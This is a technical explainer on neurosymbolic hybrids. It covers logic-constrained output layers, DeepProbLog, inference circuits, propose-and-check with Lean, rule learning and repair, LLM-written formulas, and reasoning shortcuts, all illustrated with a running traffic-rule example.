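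On the grid, every path the layer produces is valid, but 62% are wrong. The guarantee of validity matters most when an invalid answer is useless or dangerous and a valid but imperfect one is acceptable. The Warcraft routes are an example, because the wrong ones were still real routes and nearly as efficient as the best.

The network with the layer got 96.3% of the individual Warcraft squares right. The network without rules got 97.7% right, but 43% of its answers were not routes. One reason is that an ordinary last layer predicts each square separately. If two routes are equally good, it may give each square on either route a probability of 0.5, which does not describe a route. Ahmed and colleagues let their layer mix several such predictions, so that each can represent a different route.

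This ability to represent dependencies explains part of the improvement. On 12 tasks with hierarchies of labels, such as "a cat is an animal", Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with an earlier design that also guarantees consistency. Their layer got significantly more answers completely right on 11 of them. On images of microscopic algae, for instance, the share of completely right answers rose from 48% to 59%.

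More recent tests confirm that consistent outputs are not always accurate. Bortolotti and colleagues used the layer with expert-written rules on 18 tasks. The F1 score was 0.98 for adding handwritten digits, but 0.58 on BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes, and 0.31 on ROAD-R, a set of driving videos. A wrong rule also does more harm in a layer than in a penalty, because if the rule excludes a correct answer, a network with the layer can never give that answer, while a penalty only makes it less likely.

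### Neural predicates in a logic program

The layer works on a fixed list of yes-or-no outputs, so a rule about "every object in the scene" needs a separate copy for each object. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that semantic loss has the same limit, since it covers only propositional logic, while DeepProbLog's rules can contain variables.

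Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) presented this language in *DeepProbLog*. They started from ProbLog, an existing logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, and let a neural network supply some of those probabilities. A predicate that gets its probability this way is a neural predicate. The traffic rule needs two of them:

```
nn(ped_net, [X]) :: pedestrian(X).
nn(light_net, [X]) :: red_light(X).
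stop(X) :- pedestrian(X).
stop(X) :- red_light(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and X can be any image. With the earlier outputs of 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.3 for a red light, the program again gives "stop" a probability of 0.58.

The standard demonstration is adding handwritten digits. Its program has two lines:

```
nn(digit_net, [X], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(X, D).
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.
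```

In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, an extended account of the language, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) work through a query that asks how probable it is that two images add up to 1. The program first finds the ways to get 1, which are 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, and ignores the digits from 2 to 9. It then runs the network on both images. Suppose the network gives the first image 0.8 for the digit 0 and 0.1 for the digit 1, and the second image 0.2 and 0.6. Then

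P(sum is 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

The same calculation allows the network to learn digits from sums. If the labelled sum is 1, then "0 + 1" accounts for 0.48/0.50 = 96% of the probability. For the first image, this has the same effect on the weights as a soft label of 0.96 for 0 and 0.04 for 1. Gradient descent raises the output for 0 and lowers all the others, even though nobody has labelled the image itself.

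Manhaeve and colleagues compared this program with an ordinary network that receives both numbers as images and chooses among all possible sums:

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
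| | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

The rule helps most when examples are scarce, though the result for 300 examples varied greatly between training runs. It also lets the network be reused for new tasks. A digit network trained only on one-digit sums scored 93.4% on two-digit numbers without further training, because only the program had to change. Wrong labels also reduce the hybrid's accuracy less. When random numbers replaced 60% of the sums in the training data, the hybrid scored 92.9%, compared with 52.7% for the ordinary network.

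These comparisons favour DeepProbLog in one respect: its program contains the definition of addition, which the ordinary network has to learn. They therefore measure the benefit of a correct and complete rule. An engineer whose rules may be wrong or incomplete should expect a smaller benefit.

DeepProbLog guarantees that the answer's probability follows from the rules and the network's outputs. It cannot correct the network's perception errors, which accumulate as a rule uses more images. An accuracy of 97.2% on sums of two images implies that the network classifies about 98.6% of single digits correctly. At that rate, accuracy on sums of four images should be about 94.5%, close to the 95.2% and 93.4% that Manhaeve and colleagues measured. A correct sum does not prove that the network classified the digits correctly, since it may have learned the wrong meanings for them.

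### Why exact inference can be expensive

Computing these probabilities is hard because different reasons for the same conclusion can hold at once. For the traffic rule, adding the chances of a pedestrian and a red light gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which counts the scenes with both twice. A program could avoid this by listing every combination of facts and adding up the probabilities of those where the conclusion holds, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra fact.

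Circuits can shorten the calculation. To build one, the program rewrites the formula so that its alternatives exclude each other. "Pedestrian or red light" becomes "pedestrian, or else no pedestrian and a red light". Every "or" can then become an addition and every "and" a multiplication. If the probability of a pedestrian is 0.4 and that of a red light is 0.3, the result is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. The multiplications are correct as long as the two sides of each "and" share no facts. ProbLog, semantic loss and the output layer rely on such circuits. Once the circuit is built, the time to compute the probability and its derivatives grows only in proportion to the circuit's size.

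A circuit saves time by reusing intermediate results. Two four-digit numbers consist of eight images, so there are 100 million possible readings. But a column of the sum depends on the columns to its right only through the carry, which is 0 or 1. A program that adds column by column has to consider at most 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 cases per column, or 800 in total. The saving can be even larger for paths. Ahmed and colleagues point out that listing each permitted outcome in their pathfinding experiments would require trillions of entries.

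Not every rule has such a convenient structure. Xu and colleagues note that for some rules, building the circuit is hard in theory, and engineers have to hope that their software finds a compact one. Building the circuit is usually the slow part in practice too. In DeepProbLog's digit-addition task, preparing the circuit took about 0.01 seconds per example, and running the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds. In a simplified poker game with a longer program, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. DeepProbLog can reuse a circuit for similar queries, so one circuit for each of the 19 possible sums is enough for all the examples of one-digit addition.

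If even the circuit is too large, a program can use an approximation. Scallop, a newer system similar to DeepProbLog, can keep only the k most probable ways to reach a conclusion. With k = 1, the query about a sum of 1 would return 0.48 instead of 0.50, a small error. The error is larger early in training, when the network cannot yet tell the digits apart and gives each a probability of 0.1. There are then ten equally probable ways to get a sum of 9, with a total probability of 0.10. If the program keeps only one of them, it returns 0.01, and the network learns from a single pair of digits that is probably wrong.

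### Speed and memory of three frameworks

In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) programmed the same four tasks in DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS. DomiKnowS treats rules as constraints, and can use an optimisation solver to find the best answer that satisfies them. The table gives the time per example in milliseconds, first for training and then for use:

| Task | DomiKnowS | DeepProbLog | Scallop |
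|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 37.7 / 2.3 | 5.8 / 3.2 | 6.5 / 2.4 |
| Who works where (artificial data) | 14.9 / 14.3 | 20.7 / 20.5 | 1.5 / 1.1 |
| Properties of two lists of numbers | 77.5 / 69.6 | 5.5 / 5.1 | 0.9 / 0.2 |
| Is a red shape above a blue circle? | 81.0 / 60.5 | 755.1 / 363.8 | 13.2 / 22.7 |

DeepProbLog trained as fast as Scallop on digit addition, the task DeepProbLog's developers made popular, but 57 times slower on the question about shapes. One pass through the 1,000 training images for that question took Scallop 13 seconds and DeepProbLog nearly 13 minutes. A likely cause is that the alternatives overlap. A picture contains up to five objects, so there are up to 20 ordered pairs to check, and the same red shape can belong to several of them. DeepProbLog also used 3.8 gigabytes of memory on the shapes question, while Scallop used 0.3.

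Sinha and colleagues report no accuracy figures. Part of Scallop's advantage comes from efficient programming and part may come from approximation, but the table doesn't show whether the approximation made any answers worse. An engineer choosing between the two should measure both speed and accuracy on their own task.

Some differences in what the frameworks allow may matter more than differences of milliseconds in speed. DomiKnowS can learn from labels for the individual symbols as well as for the final answer. In the second task, DeepProbLog could not train on two conclusions with separate labels, so Sinha and colleagues had to combine them into one. All three frameworks require the user to connect the raw data to the symbols, and in DeepProbLog the user must do much of this by hand.

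### A network that proposes and a checker that decides

The symbolic component can also check the network's outputs without changing the network. Suppose the driving network samples complete outcomes from its distribution, and a checker discards each one that breaks the rule. The accepted outcomes then have exactly the probabilities in the "after" column of the output layer's table. Since 49.6% of the sampled outcomes pass, getting an accepted one takes about two attempts on average.

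Propose-and-check can therefore give the same guarantee as the layer, without needing a circuit. The checker evaluates only one outcome at a time, which is easy even for complicated rules. But if one in a million of the network's proposals satisfies a rule, the system needs about a million proposals for each accepted one. The engineer can reduce this number by training a better network or by giving the network the reason the checker rejected its last proposal.

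Mathematics suits this design particularly well. In autumn 2026, AI systems found proofs for several long-open problems in mathematics and computer science, and the proof checker Lean accepted formal versions of them. A proof in Lean is a piece of code, and a small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The traffic rule gives a very short example:

```
theorem must_stop (P R S : Prop)
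  (rule : P ∨ R → S) (ped : P) : S :=
  rule (Or.inl ped)
```

The first two lines state the theorem that the car stops, given the rule and the fact that there is a pedestrian. The last line is the proof. `Or.inl` turns a proof of P into a proof of "P or R", and `rule` turns that into a proof of S. If a network proposed `Or.inr ped` instead, Lean would reject it, because `Or.inr` needs a proof of R and `ped` is a proof of P. Lean's check does not depend on how the network found the proof or how many attempts failed first.

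People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, since Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This is much less work than checking a proof that may be hundreds of pages long. A similar risk arises when a network translates an ordinary question into logic for a theorem prover, because if the translation is wrong, a valid proof answers a different question. LINC, which Srinivasan, Dash and colleagues (2025) describe in *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design*, works this way.

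Srinivasan and colleagues apply propose-and-check to a field where nobody can define the goal exactly. They want small molecules that bind to a particular protein and might become drugs. In their main case, they know five molecules that bind to it, one of which is toxic. There may be up to 10⁶⁰ small molecules, so sampling at random and discarding the bad ones could take far too long. Their system learns a logical description of promising molecules from the known ones. This description guides a language model, and the system rejects any molecule that does not fit it.

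On well-understood proteins, the results were statistically comparable to the best existing methods. For a less understood protein, experts judged several of the new molecules worth making and testing. But an accepted molecule has only passed a check on properties that a computer can calculate or predict, such as its weight, likely toxicity and expected binding strength, so laboratory tests are still needed to find out whether it works as a drug.

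Even rare errors in the checker matter, because the network makes so many attempts. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is good, and the checker accepts every good proposal but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of a thousand proposals, it will accept the good one and about ten bad ones, so only about 9% of the accepted proposals are good. A better network would raise this share, but a network trained on the checker's results may also learn to produce the kinds of bad proposals the checker accepts. Lean accepts bad proposals so rarely that the number of attempts hardly matters.

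In a car, a checker could decide exactly whether a planned manoeuvre keeps the braking distance shorter than the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. If the plan fails this check, the car cannot wait for many more attempts, so it needs a safe fallback such as braking. Like a proof about the braking network, the check is useful only if the perception network has detected the obstacle.

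## Obtaining the rules for a hybrid

The designs described so far all start from rules that someone has already written. An engineer can get those rules from an expert, learn them from data, or have a language model translate a written description into logic:

| Source | What it needs | Main cost | How errors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Someone who knows both the subject and logic | Skilled time | Forgotten cases, and formulas that differ from what the expert meant |
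| Data | Labelled examples and a list of predicates the rules may use | Search time, which can grow steeply with the list | Rules that fit the examples but fail on new cases |
| Language model | A clear description and a list of variables | Someone's time to review the result | Formulas that do not run, or that run but mean something else |

Bortolotti and colleagues regard the expert's work as a bottleneck, because someone has to identify the relevant knowledge and then write it as formulas. For driving, Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Theory Revision through Predicate Invention*, consider it infeasible to encode all traffic rules and safety conditions. They also show how an expert's rule can be incomplete. The task is to pick out photographs by Alice or Bob that show a bird or a fish. The data list the photographer and whether the animal has hollow bones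 or gills, so the expert writes

(Alice ∨ Bob) ∧ (hollow bones ∨ gills).

This formula rejects penguins, which are birds without hollow bones. The expert may not notice until someone tests the formula on a photograph of a penguin.

### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming, or ILP, searches for a logic program that is true of all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Suppose an engineer has four labelled scenes:

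| Scene | Known facts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a | a person on the road | stop |
| b | a person on the pavement | go |
| c | a red light | stop |
| d | a paper bag on the road | go |

The positive examples are stop(a) and stop(c), and the negative ones are stop(b) and stop(d). "Stop if the scene has a person" is true of scene a, but also of scene b. "Stop if something is on the road" is true of a, but also of d. Requiring both conditions of the same object leaves only a. Scene c still needs a rule, so the finished program has two:

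```
stop(S) :- has(S, X), person(X), on_road(X).
stop(S) :- red_light(S).
```

The ILP system POPPER uses failed programs to narrow its search. If a program is true of a negative example, every more general program is too, so POPPER can skip them all. If a program misses a positive example, every more specific program also misses it, so POPPER can skip those as well.

The four scenes also fit a program that stops when a person is anywhere in the scene and any object is on the road. ILP systems usually prefer shorter programs, and this one needs an extra condition to introduce the second object. A fifth scene, with a person on the pavement and a paper bag on the road, would rule it out.

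The user has to supply the vocabulary. If the list of predicates did not include "red light", no program could separate scene c from an empty road. Some systems can add predicates of their own, which researchers call predicate invention. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, give a standard example, in which the system knows only "mother" and "father" and has to define "grandparent":

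```
grandparent(X, Z) :- inv(X, Y), inv(Y, Z).
inv(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
inv(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
```

The invented predicate, inv, means "parent". Without it, the program would need four rules, one for each combination of mother and father, and a definition of "great-grandparent" would need eight. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) says smaller programs are generally preferable because most systems struggle to learn large ones. But *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) describes predicate invention as notoriously difficult and says most ILP systems do not support it. Cropper and Morel's extension of POPPER supports it, and the user does not have to specify in advance how many arguments the new predicate takes.

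### Learning rules and perception together

ILP learns rules from facts such as "there is a person on the road", but a camera supplies only images. If people have labelled enough images with these facts, a network can first learn to recognise them, and ILP can then learn the rules. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) compares learning without such labels to a chicken-and-egg problem, because the network needs rules to determine what its outputs should be, and the rule learner needs the network's outputs to find the rules.

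*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) presents a system called NSIL. In one task, its training data are pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. As a first guess, the rule learner finds a short program that can produce every label in the data. The network then trains on the data once, using this program much as DeepProbLog uses a given one. NSIL measures how well the network and the program together predict the labels, turns the results into weighted examples, and uses them to search for a better program. It repeats the training and the search for a fixed number of rounds.

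Cunnington and colleagues illustrate the weights with a wrong program that correctly predicts only 5% of the pairs labelled 3. The program gives 3 for the digit combinations (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 3). For pairs labelled 3, the network always predicts (1, 2), with 75% confidence, so NSIL gives a weight of 75 to the example "(1, 2) gives 3". NSIL also divides the 95% error rate among the three combinations, so "(0, 4) does not give 3" and "(2, 3) does not give 3" each get a weight of about 32. The rule learner minimises the program's length plus the total weight of the examples the program violates. The current program violates the last two examples, which adds about 63 to its total, while addition violates none.

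In a second task, the label is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus 9 if the first is odd. NSIL learned the correct rules, shown here with simpler variable names:

```
result(A, B, Label) :- even(A), Label = B.
result(A, B, Label) :- not even(A), plus_nine(B, Label).
```

The table compares NSIL's accuracy with that of NeurASP, a system that trains the same kind of network but receives the correct rules:

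| Training pairs | Addition, rules learned | Addition, rules given | Even or odd, rules learned | Even or odd, rules given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| 2,400 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| 1,200 | 87.8% | 91.5% | 95.1% | 95.0% |

Having to learn the rules made little difference except on addition with the fewest examples. In an earlier account of NSIL, *Inductive Learning of Complex Knowledge from Raw Data*, Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2022) also tried 240 pairs. With these, the network classified 88.7% of single digits correctly in the even-or-odd task but only 12.4% in the addition task, little better than guessing. The labels in the even-or-odd task contain more information. For example, a label of 10 means that the first digit is odd and the second is 1, whereas in the addition task it fits nine different pairs of digits.

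Addition is also an easy rule to guess. Rader and Russo point out that subtraction cannot produce the larger sums and multiplication cannot produce 13, so the labels alone favour addition. The even-or-odd task is a better test because addition can produce all of its labels with a shorter program than the correct rules. NSIL found the correct rules in the second round when addition was in the vocabulary and in the first round when it was not, as we would expect if NSIL guessed addition first whenever it could.

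In both tasks, people had already supplied the useful predicates, including "even" and "plus nine", and told NSIL that each image shows one of ten digits. A larger vocabulary can make the search very slow. With addition and all the predicates from "plus one" to "plus nine", NSIL took about 15 minutes to find the even-or-odd rules. Adding subtraction, multiplication and division raised the time to 16 hours.

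NSIL can also learn more complicated rules from yes-or-no labels. In the hitting set problem, each example contains groups of digits, and the label is "yes" if some choice of at most two digits includes a member of every group. The groups {1}, {1, 3} and {4} get a "yes" because 1 and 4 are enough, while {1}, {2, 3} and {4} get a "no" because they need three digits. After training on 1,502 examples, NSIL labelled 99.6% of new ones correctly, and 87.5% when pictures of clothing replaced the digits. Its rules could also be used to list the suitable choices, which were not in the labels.

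Rader and Russo found only two systems in their field, NSIL and NeuralFastLAS, that learn both the neural network and the rules without pretraining. They conclude that the approach works on simple examples but tends to get stuck on wrong solutions and does not scale well. The results on handwritten digits, which are among the easiest images to classify, are weak evidence that a car could learn its traffic rules and its pedestrian detector together.

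### Repairing incomplete rules

Theory revision starts from the expert's formula and changes it in a few places, whereas learning everything from data discards whatever the expert got right. Bocklandt and colleagues' system, NeTheR, can remove a condition, add one that uses the recorded data, or add a neural concept, a new network whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. In the photograph example, NeTheR might change "hollow bones or gills" to "hollow bones or gills or N" and train the network N on the photographs. If N learned to detect wings, the formula would accept penguins.

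Training a network for every possible position would take too long, so NeTheR first estimates what each change could achieve. In an example with ten photographs, the formula accepts three of the six correct ones and two wrong ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.55. Adding "or N", where N is a network not yet trained, could change the answer for four photographs. The F1 score would be 0.86 if N classified all four correctly and 0.50 if it got them all wrong. Adding a condition on the recorded data in the same place would certainly give 0.77. If N is likely to score halfway between its worst and best results, at 0.68, the condition on recorded data is better. If earlier networks achieved 80% of the possible gain from worst to best, the expected score is 0.79, and N is worth trying. NeTheR also considers how uncertain the result is, and updates its estimate after each network it trains.

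For the main experiment, Bocklandt and colleagues generated 216 target formulas for nine datasets of photographs, music and time series. They damaged each formula by deleting variables, removed the same variables from the data, and used NeTheR to repair the formula. The average F1 score rose on every dataset, by 0.07 to 0.15. In a second experiment, which started from imperfect decision trees, the average rose on all six photograph datasets but fell by 0.03 to 0.10 on the other three. NeTheR keeps a change only if it helps on validation data, so some of the validation gains probably didn't carry over to the test data. Across both experiments, the average gain was 0.07, and a revision took about 22 minutes.

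Starting from existing rules helped most when data were scarce. With a tenth of the training data, NeTheR averaged 0.85 in the damaged-formula setting, while a neural network without rules averaged 0.26. The damaged formulas were made by deleting parts of a correct formula, so they contained only correct conditions, but an expert's formula may also contain false ones. In a test on real skin cancer diagnoses, NeTheR raised the AUROC of a decision tree from 0.850 to 0.869.

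### Whether an unnamed predicate is readable

A reader can work out that inv means "parent" because the program defines it in terms of "mother" and "father", but the neural concept N has no such definition. Bocklandt and colleagues argue that "gills and N" is still easier to interpret than N alone, and suggest using standard explanation methods to find out what N detects. Adding neural concepts makes a formula less readable, which they accept in exchange for accuracy.

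A high score does not show that the neural concept N has a useful meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the target formula is true of every bird without iridescent legs, which is nearly every bird. The damaged formula had an F1 score of 0.78, and the repaired one, with N and an extra condition, reached 0.99. A concept that output "yes" for every photograph would probably have done about as well, so N may have learned nothing about birds.

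Gentili and colleagues tested whether language models can name invented predicates from their rules. When they hid the name "parent" in a definition of "grandparent", six of the seven models found it. On a larger set of family rules, three models named every predicate correctly, while two named none correctly. For 24 predicates from a chemistry dataset, they could not tell whether the suggested names were meaningful and concluded that an expert would have to decide. They ran most of these tests in early 2025, and newer models would probably do better, but someone would still need to check the names. A neural concept has no rules to show a language model, so someone has to name it from the inputs that activate it, which can produce misleading labels, as it can when naming a neuron.

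*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes having a language model suggest new predicates, with names and definitions, and a logic system check whether they explain the examples. It calls this a research programme rather than a completed result. The logic system can check a predicate's definition but not whether its name is suitable. Good names may also help readers less than one would expect. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a study in which people used logic programs to answer questions about a family tree. Encouraging them to think of meaningful names for the intermediate concepts did not measurably improve their understanding.

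### Language models that write rules

A language model can also write the rules from a description, a task researchers call auto-formalisation. In October 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues introduced auto-nesy-bench, a set of 18 tasks that includes digit sums, sudoku and driving scenes. The model receives a description of the rule and a complete list of variables with their meanings. It writes a formula in one of five formats, three of which are Python libraries, and can correct its syntax errors. A program then compares the formula with an expert's by counting the truth-value assignments each allows.

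The earlier rule that the car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear, (G ∧ C) → F, allows seven of the eight assignments. Suppose the language model leaves out the condition that the road is clear and writes G → F, which allows six. All six are valid, so precision is 6/6 = 1. The formula misses one of the seven valid assignments, so recall is 6/7, or about 0.86, and the F1 score is about 0.92.

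In the lost assignment, the light is green, the road is blocked and the car stands still. An output layer that enforces the mistaken formula can never produce it. Suppose the network is certain that the road is blocked, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to green and 0.3 to forward. Under the intended rule, the car stands still with probability 0.7. Under the mistaken formula, "green, blocked, forward" has a probability of 0.27/0.37, or about 0.73, so the car drives into the obstacle.

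Bortolotti and colleagues call a formula strict if it allows only valid assignments but excludes some valid ones, and permissive if it allows every valid assignment and some invalid ones. A formula that allows all eight assignments here is permissive, with a precision of 7/8, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.93. That score is almost the same as the strict formula's, but the permissive formula's only error is to let the car wait at a green light when the road is clear. The F1 score depends on the number of assignments, not on how likely or dangerous they are.

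### Scores and effect on the final predictor

Bortolotti and colleagues tested 11 language models with public weights, the largest with 117 billion parameters. The table shows four of them, averaged over formats and prompts, with detailed descriptions of the rules:

| Language model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Formulas with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 7.8% |
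| gemma4-31b | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 3.9% |
| qwen3-8b | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 30.6% |
| gemma3-27b | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 55.6% |

Recall was usually higher than precision, so the formulas tended to be permissive. A detailed description raised the average F1 score across all models from 0.33 to 0.46. The format also affected the score, which averaged 0.58 with the best Python library and 0.36 with the standard file format for logic solvers. On two older sets of problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.96 and 0.32, so a good result on one kind of rule is weak evidence of a good result on another.

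With the best format and prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 were exactly equivalent to the expert's. Of two smaller models, one failed to provide a working predictor on six tasks and the other on seven. When Bortolotti and colleagues built the usable formulas into output layers, the average F1 score of the final predictions was less than 0.03 below the score with expert formulas.

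Even that small loss may not come from wrong rules. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, three language models wrote formulas equivalent to the expert's, yet the predictors that used them scored 0.08 or 0.09 lower. Equivalent formulas allow the same outputs, so something else must have caused the difference, such as variation between training runs.

Formulas that were too permissive did little damage. For the Warcraft routes, two language models wrote formulas that allowed 1.75 times as many assignments as the expert's, and the F1 score fell by only 0.01 and 0.03. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the network learned from the training data to avoid the extra assignments. It may not avoid them on inputs unlike the training data. The worst of the formulas that were too strict allowed only 2% of the valid assignments in a task about patterns of shapes, and the score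 fell by 0.11. The score on that task also fell by 0.04 and 0.05 with the other two models' formulas, which were equivalent to the expert's, so the strict error explains only part of the fall.

The benchmark supplies the variables, so it does not test whether a language model would include "the road is clear" unprompted. An engineer can check a short formula by listing what it forbids. The intended rule forbids one assignment and G → F forbids two. The extra one is waiting at a green light behind an obstacle, which any driver would see should be allowed. For longer formulas, the engineer can run the rule on recordings of correct driving, where any violation shows that the rule is too strict. Those recordings cannot show that a rule is too permissive. Detecting that requires an example of something the car should never do, like the negative examples in ILP.

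## Checking that a hybrid's symbols mean what they are called

A traffic rule can be correct even when its symbols track the wrong things. In the rule S ↔ (P ∨ R), P is named "pedestrian", but the name has no effect on the network. Training determines which scenes switch P on, and in most hybrids the training labels are only final answers, such as "stop" or "go".

*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) calls a hybrid output-correct on an input if its final answer is right, and symbol-correct if the network passes the right symbols to the rules. When the rules are right, correct symbols guarantee a correct answer, but wrong symbols can also produce one. A hybrid that adds handwritten digits can read a 3 and a 5 as two 4s and still answer 8. For the rule "exactly one of these two bits is 1", a network can get every answer right while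 reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

A network takes a reasoning shortcut when it satisfies the rules without giving the symbols their intended meanings. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) separates cases where the network satisfies the rules trivially, for example by labeling every digit 0, from cases where it gives the symbols a different meaning that also fits the rules. Training the network on the true sums would rule out the all-zero solution, but a consistent change of meaning can remain possible however many correct labels the network is given.

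### Counting the shortcuts in the traffic rule

A scene in the running example has one of four states: a clear road, a pedestrian only, a red light only, or both. The network reports one of these states, and the rule turns the report into an action. A mapping from true to reported states gives perfect labels if every report leads to the right action. A clear road must be reported as clear, because any other report would stop the car. Each of the other three states can be reported as any of those three, since they all lead to "stop". That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, one of them intended and the other 26 shortcuts.

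Now add a second task that depends on the pedestrian alone, such as switching on a warning lamp exactly when someone is on the road:

| True state | Reports allowed by "stop if either" | Reports allowed by both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | 3 | 2 |
| Red light only | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |
| Mappings in total | 27 | 4 |

All four remaining mappings identify the pedestrian correctly. The three shortcuts among them are wrong only about the red light, and only when there is also a pedestrian. They would be harmless under the rule that lets an emergency vehicle pass a red light if nobody is on the road. However, labels for the warning lamp are in effect labels for "pedestrian", so this second task takes as much work as labelling that symbol.

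These counts assume that all four states occur in training with correct labels, that the network can learn any mapping, and that it always gives the same report, with certainty, for the same true state. If no training scene has both a pedestrian and a red light, the network can report any of the four states for that scene, and the first count rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

Changing the architecture removes the shortcuts without a second task. Suppose the "pedestrian" output receives only the part of the image that shows the road, and the "red light" output only the part that shows the traffic light. Each output can then match its fact, reverse it, always be yes or always be no, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 mappings. When there is no pedestrian and no red light, both outputs must be no, so neither can reverse its fact or always be yes. When there is only a pedestrian, the "red light" output is still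 no, so the "pedestrian" output must be yes. By the same argument, the "red light" output must be yes when there is only a red light, which leaves only the intended mapping.

This count needs only three of the four states in training, but it assumes that neither part of the image reveals what is in the other and that the builders assigned the parts to the outputs correctly. If the assignment were learned in training instead, the two symbols could swap meanings, and two mappings would fit.

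### Why more data may not help

The general account treats a hybrid as two functions. The network f turns an input into a report about the concepts, and the rules β turn the report into a label. Let α(g) be the report that the network gives when the true concept state is g. In their overview of the field, Marconato and colleagues give the number of shortcuts of this fixed kind as

Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1,

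where the sum runs over all mappings α that the network can learn, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The final −1 removes the intended mapping.

This number depends on the rules, the data, the loss and the class of networks. The rules determine which states share a label. If the car had a different correct response to each of the four states, only one mapping would fit. The data determine how many states the condition has to cover. The loss can exclude mappings that fit the labels but do badly on some further measure. The class of networks determines which mappings are in the sum, which is why separating the image into parts was so effective.

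If two concept states lead to the same label and the network can learn any function, the labels cannot identify the right network. A network that reports "red light only" wherever the intended network reports "pedestrian only" would give every label the same probability, so no amount of data could favour either. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Bembenek and Murray add that the result assumes the network has no other information about the symbols, for instance from earlier training.

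The number of mappings that fit the labels grows quickly, because M states that share a label contribute a factor of Mᴹ. With a third reason to stop, such as a stop sign, seven of the eight states are labelled "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings fit.

A network can also split probability between descriptions of the same scene. For a lone pedestrian, it might give "pedestrian only" a probability of 0.6 and "red light only" 0.4, and the rule would still output "stop" with certainty. There are infinitely many such mixtures whenever at least two fixed mappings fit.

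So far, the rules have been given and correct. A hybrid that also learns its rules can go wrong in more ways, because a wrong rule can compensate for wrong symbols. Suppose the network reverses both symbols, so that "pedestrian" means a road without pedestrians and "red light" means no red light. Under the fixed rule, the car would stop on a clear road and training would correct the error. But if the system can learn the rule "stop unless both symbols are true", it will predict every label correctly with both symbols still reversed. Marconato and colleagues call errors like this joint reasoning shortcuts, and report that such a system does not always learn the correct rules even when it is trained with labels for the concepts.

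### When shortcuts provably vanish

Under certain conditions, ruling out the fixed shortcuts also rules out the mixtures. According to a theorem in the overview by Marconato and colleagues, if there are no fixed shortcuts, any hybrid that fits the labels perfectly has the right concepts. The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the rules are correct. It also assumes that mixing two states that call for different answers never makes the reasoning component more confident. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss meet this last condition, but some fuzzy methods may not. The theorem applies to perfect training on unlimited data, so a real network can still assign the wrong concepts to some inputs.

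Another result covers hybrids that apply one network separately to each part of the input, such as each digit in a sum. It requires that k copies of one concept always have a different label from k copies of any other. Addition meets this requirement because 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 are different. If the network reads 3 as 5, the hybrid will eventually be given two 3s and output 10 instead of 6. As the share of wrong labels falls to zero, so does the share of wrong concepts, at worst in proportion to the k-th root of the label error. The bound involves a root because a rare misreading shows up clearly in the label only when it happens to all k parts at once. With two digits, a label error of 0.01% is therefore compatible with a concept error of about 1%, up to a constant factor.

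The rule "exactly one of these two bits is 1" fails the requirement because 0, 0 and 1, 1 have the same label. A network that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 for both bits still gets every label right, so the labels never reveal the error, even though the network processes the bits separately.

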